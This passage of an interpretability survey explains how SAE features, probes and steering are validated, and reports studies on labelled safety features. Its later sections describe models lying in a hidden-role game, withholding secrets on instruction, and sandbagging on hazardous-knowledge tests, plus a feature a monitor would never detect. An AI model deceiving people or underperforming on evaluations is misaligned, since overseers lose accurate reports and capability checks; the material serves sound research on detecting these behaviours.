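In unmodified models, standard interventions rarely failed this better test, with at most 0.8% of successes depending on neurons outside their normal ranges. The share was about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers barred DAS from the most obvious directions. The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring, because the test detected at most 2.6% of planted routes that used unusual combinations of individually normal values. Liu and Chen also note that such routes may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient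 to control behaviour.

The size of an effect can also mislead. In the small network, patching the whole hidden state from input 1 moves the output from 5 to 1. Patching only along the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 moves it to −3, twice as far, because this patch leaves out other changes that would have raised the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, for small changes, the effects of a change's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole change, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the remaining parts have the opposite effect.

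A direction that DAS learned in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's answer on movie reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding ever larger effects. They recommend patching the whole state as a reference. A team that tries thousands of SAE features and keeps the one with the largest effect is also selecting for large effects.

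### Steering across a grid

A further problem with steering is that the conclusion can change with the steering strength. A dose-response curve shows this by plotting behaviour against the steering coefficient. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen extended the idea to a grid, with coefficients as columns and three kinds of intervention as rows: one feature, several features together, and a random direction of matched size. The usual check on a label, steering one feature at one typical strength, covers only one cell of this grid.

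The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the tests used six prompts. Three invited the model to talk about its interests, and the others asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

Their first finding concerns a Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", whose top passages often began with the model denying that it had thoughts or emotions. They steered it on eight questions about the model's nature, with twelve answers per question at each strength:

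| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers the standard check called degenerate | Lexical diversity relative to unsteered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 |

Both suppressing and amplifying the feature reduced disclaimers. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, amplifying it should not have reduced them. At +500 the model often described itself as deep in contemplation, and at +1,000 it repeated such phrases in loops. The fall from 87.5% to 0% therefore came partly from a change of voice and partly from a breakdown of the text.

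Steering a Gemma feature with a similar label gave a cleaner result. At a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Lexical diversity stayed at 98% of its normal level.

Not every label failed in this way. Amplifying a Qwen feature for humans creating art raised the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 50% to 98.6% at a steering strength of +500, and suppressing it lowered the share to zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for changes of voice and found no further convincing case. But Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths where its voice might have changed, so they give no estimate of how common the problem is.

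The second finding came from suppressing three Qwen features together: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. At −500, suppressing any one of them left the recipe and the other practical answers intact. Suppressing all three kept the recipe layout but filled it with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". Five other sets of three features, matched for size, produced no such codes in 360 answers, although they damaged the text in other ways.

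This resembles compensation, in which the remaining features take over the function of the missing one. But three pushes of 500 in different directions add up to a push of about 955, so the comparison with one feature at −500 also changes the total size of the push. Pushing the philosophy feature alone by −1,000 produced invented codes in 1 of 90 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the three together, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. On Llama, suppressing one feature did about as much damage as suppressing three when the total size of the push was matched. The evidence that the features are jointly necessary is therefore weaker than the comparison at equal coefficients suggests.

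For the third finding, the researchers steered Qwen along 50 random directions, chosen to distort the residual stream about as much as the joint suppression did. Only 6 of 2,400 answers contained apparent codes, and at least three of those were ordinary phrases in brackets. The size of the distortion alone therefore doesn't explain the invented codes. The random directions still reduced lexical diversity by about a third. On Gemma, amplifying three features together made 58.3% of the practical answers degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random directions of matched size.

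The study also found that the standard check on steered text misses repeated phrases. The check looks for very short answers, a word repeated at least six times in a row, or long runs of one character. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the three Qwen features together, it flagged none of the practical answers, even though the model was recycling whole phrases and lexical diversity was only 0.35 of its normal level.

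Another common check measures how well the unsteered model predicts the steered text. It can favour the wrong result, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a real change of voice.

These results come from small models and few prompts, and answers to the same prompt are not independent. Four of the seven answers with invented codes were recipes. The SAEs for Qwen and Gemma were trained on the models before instruction tuning, which may have made their features less accurate. No human raters judged the text, and all the features came from a search for the tone that models adopt when asked about themselves. The study shows that a label can fail outside the usual cell, but it does not measure how often safety labels fail.

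### What a single steering run validates

A researcher who steered the disclaimer feature only at −1,000 would see disclaimers almost vanish and might consider the label confirmed. Steering at +500 would also remove most disclaimers, although the label implies that it should add them. Both observations are correct, but neither justifies a general claim about what the feature does.

One successful steering run shows only that adding this vector, at this strength and on these prompts, was enough to change the output in this way. That is useful if a developer plans to use exactly that setting on similar prompts. It doesn't establish what happens at half or twice the strength, or rule out damage to untested tasks. It also leaves open whether the model needs the feature, whether it uses the feature when unsteered, and whether another direction would have worked as well. A failed run supports an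 equally narrow conclusion, since the steering may have been too weak, or so strong that the text broke down before the expected behaviour could appear.

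## Why can a feature track a behaviour without controlling it?

Teams often find that a feature is active whenever a behaviour occurs, but that changing the feature has no effect on the behaviour. Sometimes this is simply because the feature responds to words that accompany the behaviour, shares a cause with it, or is one of several copies. Other reasons involve the geometry of activations.

### Words that accompany the behaviour

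When a model reasons step by step, it often uses words like "wait" and "let's". A feature that responds only to those words will separate reasoning from other text very well. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how common such features are in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text.

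Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active, although the text still contained no reasoning. That range includes small increases. In the three main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase.

For 248 features that passed this test, another language model searched for counterexamples. It wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 features passed. This standard is harsh because a feature fails if a determined search finds exceptions, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread across many features. In a small steering test, they increased three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B by twice their maximum activation. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions never improved and mostly fell.

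SAE training can itself favour word cues over the reasoning that accompanies them. Suppose the penalty on feature strength subtracts 0.15 from every strength and sets any strength below 0.15 to zero. A word cue with strength 1 keeps 0.85. The reasoning that accompanies it may have the same overall size but be spread evenly over 100 directions, because people can phrase the same argument in many ways. Its strength in each direction is then 0.1 (since 100 × 0.1² = 1), so the penalty removes all of it. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised SAE whose dictionary contains all the right directions. Deception also takes many forms, so a "deception" feature could be a cue that accompanies deception.

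### A shared cause

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to lie. The word "lie" activates a feature, and the instruction makes the model's answers false through a separate pathway. The feature is then active whenever the model lies, but ablating it has no effect on the lying.

An independent researcher described a similar puzzle on a public forum, after fine-tuning Gemma 4 E4B to adopt a personality given as numbers in the system prompt, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Some features at the position of the number tracked its value with correlations of around 0.9, but steering them had little or no reliable effect on the personality of the answers. Steering along a direction computed by contrasting high-trait and low-trait prompts did change it.

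The researcher then ranked the SAE's features by how closely their decoder directions matched this working direction. For neuroticism, the features that tracked the number had a median rank of 7,695, and none was in the top 32. Features that distinguished anxious text from calm text had a median rank of 70, and 11 were in the top 32. Some of that agreement is expected, because these features and the working direction were both found by contrasting high-trait and low-trait prompts.

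In a follow-up with 90 answers, the stated neuroticism score had almost no correlation (−0.015) with the neuroticism of the answers. The score may have had little influence on the trait, in which case there is no reason to expect a feature that tracks the score to control the trait. The experiment still shows that a feature can track a stated score closely and be useless for changing the trait.

The same researcher found that tracking and control overlapped much more for refusal. Of the top 32 features that detected harmful requests, 13 were also among the top 32 that made up the refusal direction. Steering against that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and steering towards it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 90%.

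### Redundant copies

A dictionary can contain several features for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives three possible causes: too little pressure towards sparsity, unbalanced training data, and training that settles into a solution with duplicates. Ablating one copy leaves the others in place, so the behaviour may continue even though the label is right. The survey suggests looking for features with similar decoder directions and for features that tend to be active together.

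Looking for features that are active together can miss some copies of a feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes "feature sharding", in which features have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoders, and so are active at different positions. On average, 21.5% of feature pairs with similar decoder directions were active at largely separate positions.

Suppose one "deception" feature is active only in emails and a near-duplicate is active only in dialogue. Steering with either adds almost the same vector, so both would pass a steering test. But ablating the email feature would do nothing in dialogue, where it is inactive.

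### Reading directions and steering directions

A probe can read a property almost perfectly and still give a poor direction for steering. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation holds a truth signal, +1 or −1, plus some noise, and the second coordinate holds the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best direction for reading truth is (1, −1). But true and false statements differ only along (1, 0). A push of length 2 along (1, 0) changes a signal of −1 to +1. A push of the same length along (1, −1) moves the first coordinate by only 1.41 and the second by −1.41, which may change something unrelated.

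Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, such as true and false answers. Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, which helps a probe. With a very large λ, it gives the mean difference Δμ, a common choice of steering vector.

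The researchers measured truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare steering fairly, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. In all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The best probes ranked an example with the property above one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference.

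How well a probe's direction steers, compared with the mean difference, depends on the property. Steering along the best probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the mean difference for truthfulness, and 99% to 111% for sentiment. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answers such as "I don't know", the probe's direction worked about as well as the mean difference in two of the three models. A team therefore can't judge from a probe's accuracy whether its direction will steer well. However, these directions came from a formula, and probes trained in other ways may behave differently.

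Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split among SAE features. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions wrongly, and used a probe that could still separate true statements from false ones. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction did affect behaviour. The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features, chosen in different ways:

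| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both the alignment and the gradient rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Decoder direction most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient of the model's answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

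Ablating the features most aligned with the probe moved its reading three times as much as ablating the features that ranked high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. Alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is, and ablating a barely active feature removes almost nothing. The probe was still a useful source of candidates, since the most effective set also came from it once the researchers took activation into account.

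In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The experiment covers one model and one layer.

### What natural prompts leave undetermined

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains in general terms why a feature can track a behaviour without controlling it. It compares two ways of estimating what an edit will do.

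The probe-implied change is a prediction, based only on observations, of how much an edit will change the model's output. A researcher records a feature's score on many prompts and fits a straight line relating it to the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The prediction is the slope of this line, called the probe coefficient, multiplied by the amount the edit changes the score. If the slope is 0.3, an edit that adds 2 units to the score is predicted to raise the output by 0.6.

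Attribution uses the model's gradient, which records how the output would respond to a tiny change in each coordinate of the activation:

attribution = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

Here H is the activation, F is the output, ∇F(H) is the gradient, and Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes. Anyone with access to the weights can compute the gradient for a prompt in one backward pass, the same calculation developers use in training.

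Observations alone generally can't determine how much a feature affects the output. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, have activations (0, 0) on one prompt and (1, 0) on another, and the model's outputs are 0 and 1. The function F = x₁ + t·x₂ fits both prompts for any t, because x₂ is zero in both. Adding 1 to x₂ changes the output by t, which could be 5, 0 or −5. Every correlation, difference in means and probe coefficient calculated from these prompts is the same in all three cases.

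Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, if the average edit lies even partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Their own experiments show how easily this happens. They compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, so that the probe would not just pick up differences between answers. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions. An activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those ten.

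The proof limits only what we can learn from activation records, since the gradient gives the missing slope directly. Even with activation records alone, more varied prompts would cover more directions, and someone with an independent reason to rule out most values of t could conclude more from the same data.

### Three parts of the gap

A probe can still be wrong when the edit stays within the directions that prompts do vary. Guo and colleagues show that its difference from the attribution splits exactly into three parts:

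probe-implied change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The Stein residual compares the slope of the line fitted across prompts with the model's average local slope. The two slopes can differ when the output changes nonlinearly from one prompt to another.

The omitted-variable term reflects everything else that normally changes with the feature's score. The probe's estimate of the feature's effect includes the effects of those other changes, but editing the feature doesn't produce the changes. Shared causes and redundant copies can both lead to this error.

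The edit-gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit varies between prompts. Ablation, for example, removes more where the feature is stronger. If the model is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong average effect. The covariance is zero when steering adds the same vector every time.

Guo and colleagues' two-coordinate example shows the omitted-variable term on its own. The two coordinates always have the same value, and the output equals the second. On three prompts the activations might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outputs of 1, 2 and 3. A probe on the first coordinate fits perfectly with a slope of 1, which implies that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1. But that edit changes (3, 3) to (4, 3) and the output stays at 3, so the true effect is 0. The unit h₁ in Makelov and colleagues'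 small network likewise tracked the output without affecting it.

The paper has an equally simple example for each of the other terms. Working out the actual effect of each edit shows that the attribution can be wrong too:

| Source of the gap | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
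| Omitted variable | (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the ablation example, the probe happens to give the exact effect, while attribution gives twice that. Attribution estimates the effect from the slope at the starting point, so it can be wrong when an edit moves the activation far along a curve.

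### The "Turkish" example

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues used a statistical importance method to select 39 features for this kind of question from observations alone. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature was an edit only a quarter as large, but it raised the probability to 0.403, which means that feature had been suppressing the correct answer.

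On the paper's standardised scale, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, and their selection rule required a task on which attribution had done better, so the example only illustrates the point.

Attribution also failed on the same task. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the researchers ablated ten features at once, in one case chosen by importance and in the other by attribution. The summed attributions implied that "Italian" would become more likely in both cases, but it became less likely.

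### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE for each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, finding antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. For features selected by the importance method, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. The probe therefore typically overstated the effect of a small steering edit by a factor of more than 20. Noise in the small groups of prompts doesn't explain the gap. They ran 20,000 simulations in which the true gap was zero, and none produced a median ratio as low as the observed one.

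Attribution matched the effect of very small steering steps almost perfectly, but this was nearly guaranteed because attribution uses a gradient, which by definition measures the response to a tiny change. These steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

Ablating one feature at a time was a harder test. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It often predicted zero because it read only the last token and so implied no change for any feature inactive there, while the ablations acted on every token except the first.

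A probe that covers more tokens makes a fairer comparison. When Guo and colleagues averaged over all the prompt tokens, almost all the zero predictions disappeared. These probes still overstated the attribution, and their sign differed from the attribution's 16% to 54% of the time.

Attribution became less reliable as the steering got stronger. When the steering was as large as the feature's maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the features selected by importance. At five times the maximum, this was true of 65% to 74%. At small steps, attribution correctly identified the selected feature with the largest response per unit of steering in all 28 combinations of model and task. At five times the maximum, it did so in only 5, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Golden Gate Claude's feature worked at ten times its maximum, so estimates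 of this kind may be of little use for predicting the effects of steering that strong.

Tiwari and colleagues had less success with gradients. The features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers, probably because they were ranked by gradient alone, whereas attribution multiplies the gradient by how much the edit changes the feature. Ablating an almost inactive feature barely changes it, so the effect is small even when the model is very sensitive to that feature.

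None of these tests on four models involved a safety behaviour. Each measured the log-probability of a known answer, usually a fact or a word. Honesty and refusal depend on whole answers, which are harder to summarise in one number with a useful gradient. Guo and colleagues also used only one layer in each model, and only 23 of the features selected by importance came from Llama.

### Matched features that never activate

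In a real model, nobody knows the true list of concepts that an SAE should recover. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this by training a toy model on 32 artificial concepts that it had to represent in eight dimensions. The model kept 22 concepts and dropped the rest. Bal then trained two SAEs on its activations, a good one and a deliberately degraded one, and matched each concept to the feature with the most similar decoder direction. A concept counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

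For each match, Bal presented the concept on its own 500 times and checked whether the feature was ever active:

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the feature was never active | 2 | 3 |

These figures come from a repeat of the audit under fully reproducible settings. The 77% given for the degraded SAE in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of 22 matched features were never active. Those 22 included matches below the 0.90 threshold, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed it.

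The inactive features were among the closest matches, with cosine similarities of 0.986 to 0.9998. They were inactive because the toy model saved space by storing some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single feature for each pair. The SAE's encoder sets negative values to zero, so that feature was active for one concept and never for the other. Both concepts counted as recovered because the matching ignored the sign.

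Ablating such a feature had no effect on the opposite concept, since there was no activation to remove. But steering with a negative coefficient raised that concept strongly, in one case by 310 times the average change in the other concepts. A monitor based on the feature would therefore never detect the concept, even though steering with the feature could produce it.

This failure should be rare for labels written from activating text, because a feature that is never active on a concept wouldn't be named after it. It is more likely when a team chooses features by comparing their decoder directions with a probe or a steering vector. Checking the sign of the match would catch it, as would running the SAE on a few examples of the concept.

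Most matched features in the toy model had the expected effect. In the good SAE, ablating one typically changed its concept about 134 times as much as it changed other concepts. Among active features, closer matches also tended to have more specific effects, but similarity was a weaker guide in the degraded SAE, which most needed checking. The correlation was 0.47 there, compared with 0.86 in the good SAE.

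Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by handwritten prompts. Only seven passed, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven had a feature that was never active when the concept was present. Seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate. A single feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal could not tell whether the feature represented all eight or whether the directions estimated from the prompts were too crude to separate them.

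## Which labelled features failed to control the safety behaviour they name?

Researchers have tested whether labelled features control lying, deliberate underperformance and failing to admit ignorance in open models. Some features were inactive while the behaviour occurred. Others correlated well with the behaviour, but steering them did not change it. Steering a few deception features did change what the model said, which narrows down the possible reasons for the failures.

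### Lying in a hidden-role game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) turns the party game Secret Hitler into a test of lying. The model reads a transcript of invented rounds in which it is the secret leader of the minority faction, and it wins if the other players elect it president. Two players then ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches but nobody enforces them, so the model can admit its role and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 lied least often, with 2 lies in 10 trials.

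In a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, features with the automated labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's dashboard, where feature settings ran from −1 to +1. To avoid political associations, they used a version of the game about snails and slugs. They hand-picked more than 100 features with labels related to deception, identity and concealment. Turning any single deception feature down to −1 did not stop the model from lying. With the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", it lied at both −1 and +1. With "Deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied at −1 and became incoherent at +1. Adjusting a feature for bananas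 did stop the model from mentioning them, so the dashboard could control at least some topics.

There were three exceptions. Turning "People falling for deception or trickery" up to +1 could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented lying but badly damaged the text. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", whose label has nothing to do with honesty, produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.

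This is weak evidence for a general claim. Each model played between 2 and 30 games, and DeLeeuw and colleagues give examples of steered answers rather than a success rate for each feature. They measured activations in Gemma but steered Llama, so their results don't show whether the Llama features were active during the lies. If steering at −1 only switches a feature off, as they describe it, it has no effect on a feature that is already inactive.

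The labels may also have accurately described features that respond to text about deception, but those features need not play any role when a model lies about being a snail. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, which made lying part of the game, so DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that they can't draw conclusions about spontaneous deception.

Llama 3.3 70B may also partly undo steering. *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026) describes researchers steering the model towards a feature for body positions while it answered a probability question. The model began writing about body positions, then corrected itself and returned to the mathematics. Something similar could have weakened the steering in the game, which sometimes changed the form of the lie but did not stop the model from lying.

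A second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues suggests that the SAEs still held useful information. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. The overall pattern of feature activations separated answers in which the model made the trade from refusals. The four features they list among those that differed most have labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data", and none of the labels mentions deception. The researchers did not steer these features, and the differences may partly reflect the wording of the prompts.

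*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports similar evidence from Gemma 2 27B. Lie detectors trained on SAE features from one layer did about as well as detectors trained on the raw activations, or slightly worse. The SAE had kept most of the information about lying, but a search of its labels for "deception" might not find it.

### Deception features that did change behaviour

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered the same Llama model through Goodfire's tool. They told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. They steered features for deception and roleplay one at a time, from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten samples per setting. One feature had the same "tactical deception" label that had failed in the game. For each of the six features they chart, the model almost always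 claimed to be conscious when they turned the feature down, and did so far less often when they turned it up.

These pushes were smaller than the ones that failed to stop the lying, so the dashboard's limited range can't fully explain that failure. But nobody can check whether "yes" or "no" was the honest answer to the question about consciousness, so these answers alone don't show that the features control lying. The features could instead control which character the model plays.

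*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports stronger control in Qwen3-4B. Its features came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Each of 100 prompts gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. The researchers traced which features connected words such as "hidden" to the answer. They kept a feature only if steering it flipped an answer, which left 112 "deception" features.

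They then steered the ten features that appeared most often on these prompts. Turning all ten down made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had withheld it. Turning them up made it withhold the word on 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it. Turning down just two, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", was enough to make the model reveal every secret, compared with an average of 45.8% for other pairs from the ten.

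The steering test contributed a lot to this success by first removing features that tracked secrecy without affecting it. The intervention was also strong. "Turning down" a feature meant subtracting five times its activation, so a feature at strength 2 went to −8 instead of 0. The comparison groups came from the same list of deception features, so they show that the chosen features worked better than similar ones, but not that an unrelated intervention of the same size would have failed.

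Lim and colleagues also define deception narrowly, as obeying an instruction to keep a secret. Suppressing the features may have made the model ignore the word "hidden" rather than become honest. Turning the features up also had erratic effects, making the model reveal half of the secrets it would otherwise have kept. The "AI self-disclaimer" feature showed a similar reversal.

Researchers can also steer a model's honesty without using feature labels. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover built a direction from a model's own uninstructed lies, such as those of a sales assistant hiding a product's defect. Adding the direction to the residual stream overrode an explicit instruction to keep lying. The same direction detected the uninstructed lies with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives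 0.5.) Examples of lying may therefore be a better starting point for steering honesty than a search through labels.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly on a test. This matters for safety because developers use tests to decide whether a model has dangerous abilities. In an experiment posted on a public forum, researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B on 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It answered 58.6% correctly with a normal system prompt and 15.6% when the system prompt told it to underperform.

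The researchers picked 15 features by hand from Goodfire's labels. One was "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which is close to a definition of sandbagging. They steered each feature at −1, −0.5, +0.5 and +1 with the underperformance prompt in place, and calculated how much of the lost accuracy returned:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

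A steered accuracy of 37.1%, for example, would be a recovery of 50%.

Some features related to sandbagging or awareness of being tested recovered part of the gap, and did better than most unrelated features. Others that the researchers expected to help had no significant effect, including one for optimal performance and one for emphasising accuracy and truthfulness. However, turning up a feature for Japanese emoticons helped, and so did adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was in deployment and not in an evaluation.

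The emoticon result is hard to interpret because the experiment did not include random vectors as a control. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model's weights or activations, so almost any disruption might weaken an instruction to underperform. A reader of the post asked how much accuracy a random vector at the same layer would recover. If random vectors recovered as much as the sandbagging features, the labels would have contributed nothing.

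This control matters more because of how the experiment measures recovery. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sandbagging model scored below that, which means it was avoiding right answers. An intervention that only made its choices random would raise its accuracy to 25% and count as a recovery of about 22%, without restoring any knowledge. The researchers also left invalid answers out of the calculation and acknowledged that excluding gibberish changed the results. A feature could therefore look effective while making many answers unreadable.

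One remedy is to compare each feature with random edits that damage the text about as much. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) applies this kind of control to features meant to stop models from leaking personal data. The sandbagging experiment lacks this control, so its results don't clearly show whether the labels succeeded or failed.

### Admitting ignorance

Models often invent an answer when they should admit that they don't know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features in Gemma 2 that separate names the model knows from names it doesn't, which raised the hope that features could help prevent invented answers. Steering with these features also shifted the model's answers about whether it knew a name, but only slightly.

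In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown items with an AUROC of 0.814. A probe on the raw activations reached 0.887, though the two uncertainty ranges overlapped. But steering the feature did not make the model refuse more appropriately.

Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This time the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of random sets of the same size, which could easily pass for success. Checking the answers showed otherwise:

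| Answers about known items | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

Ablating the 200 features had made the model confabulate more. The random control showed that the effect was specific to these features, but it couldn't show that the effect was the desired one. The result also needs caution because, before the ablation, the model gave correct answers about only 8% of the items classed as known.

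In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places and people, including the capital of the invented "Norlandia". One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. But amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused, and it spoiled two answers about real places or people.

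Simpler directions gave mixed results. The one that best matched the label "unknown name" was the difference between average activations on fake and real names. It separated the two perfectly, but steering along it made the model refuse less. A direction based on cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. When Galeone and colleagues rotated this direction by 15° towards one that promotes refusals, the refusal rate on subtle fakes, such as a made-up treaty, rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 real questions.

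The most careful test so far uses the original Gemma features. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, steered the unknown-name feature at different strengths and counted how often the model declined to answer:

| Edit to the feature | Change in answers that declined |
|---|---|
| Published steering strength, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points |
| The value that steering reaches, on the name's last token only | +12.0 points |
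| A value near the top of the feature's normal range, on the same token | +1.5 points |

The last change was too small to distinguish from zero. At the published strength, the added vector is about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and the feature reaches values it never had on any unedited prompt.

Che and Li also swapped the feature's value between matched questions about known and unknown names. The model normally declined questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the feature's value from the unknown name to the known one reproduced only 12% of this difference, and the reverse swap removed 7%, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Edits within the normal range can work, since setting a refusal direction to a normal value raised refusals by 29 percentage points in a separate test. Steering the unknown-name feature very strongly can make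 the model decline, but there is little evidence that the model relies on the feature at that token.

### Features that predict wrong answers

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea, that editing the features active during mistakes would correct them. The researchers looked for such features in two small Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. SAE activations predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The researchers excluded features that tracked superficial things, such as the letter of the correct option or the layout of the prompt, and chose 55 of the rest to edit.

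Each edit changed one feature, by setting it to zero, setting it to its average or increasing it. Of 41,280 edits on the tokens of the question or the options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the opposite. Editing the chosen features corrected only 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random active features.

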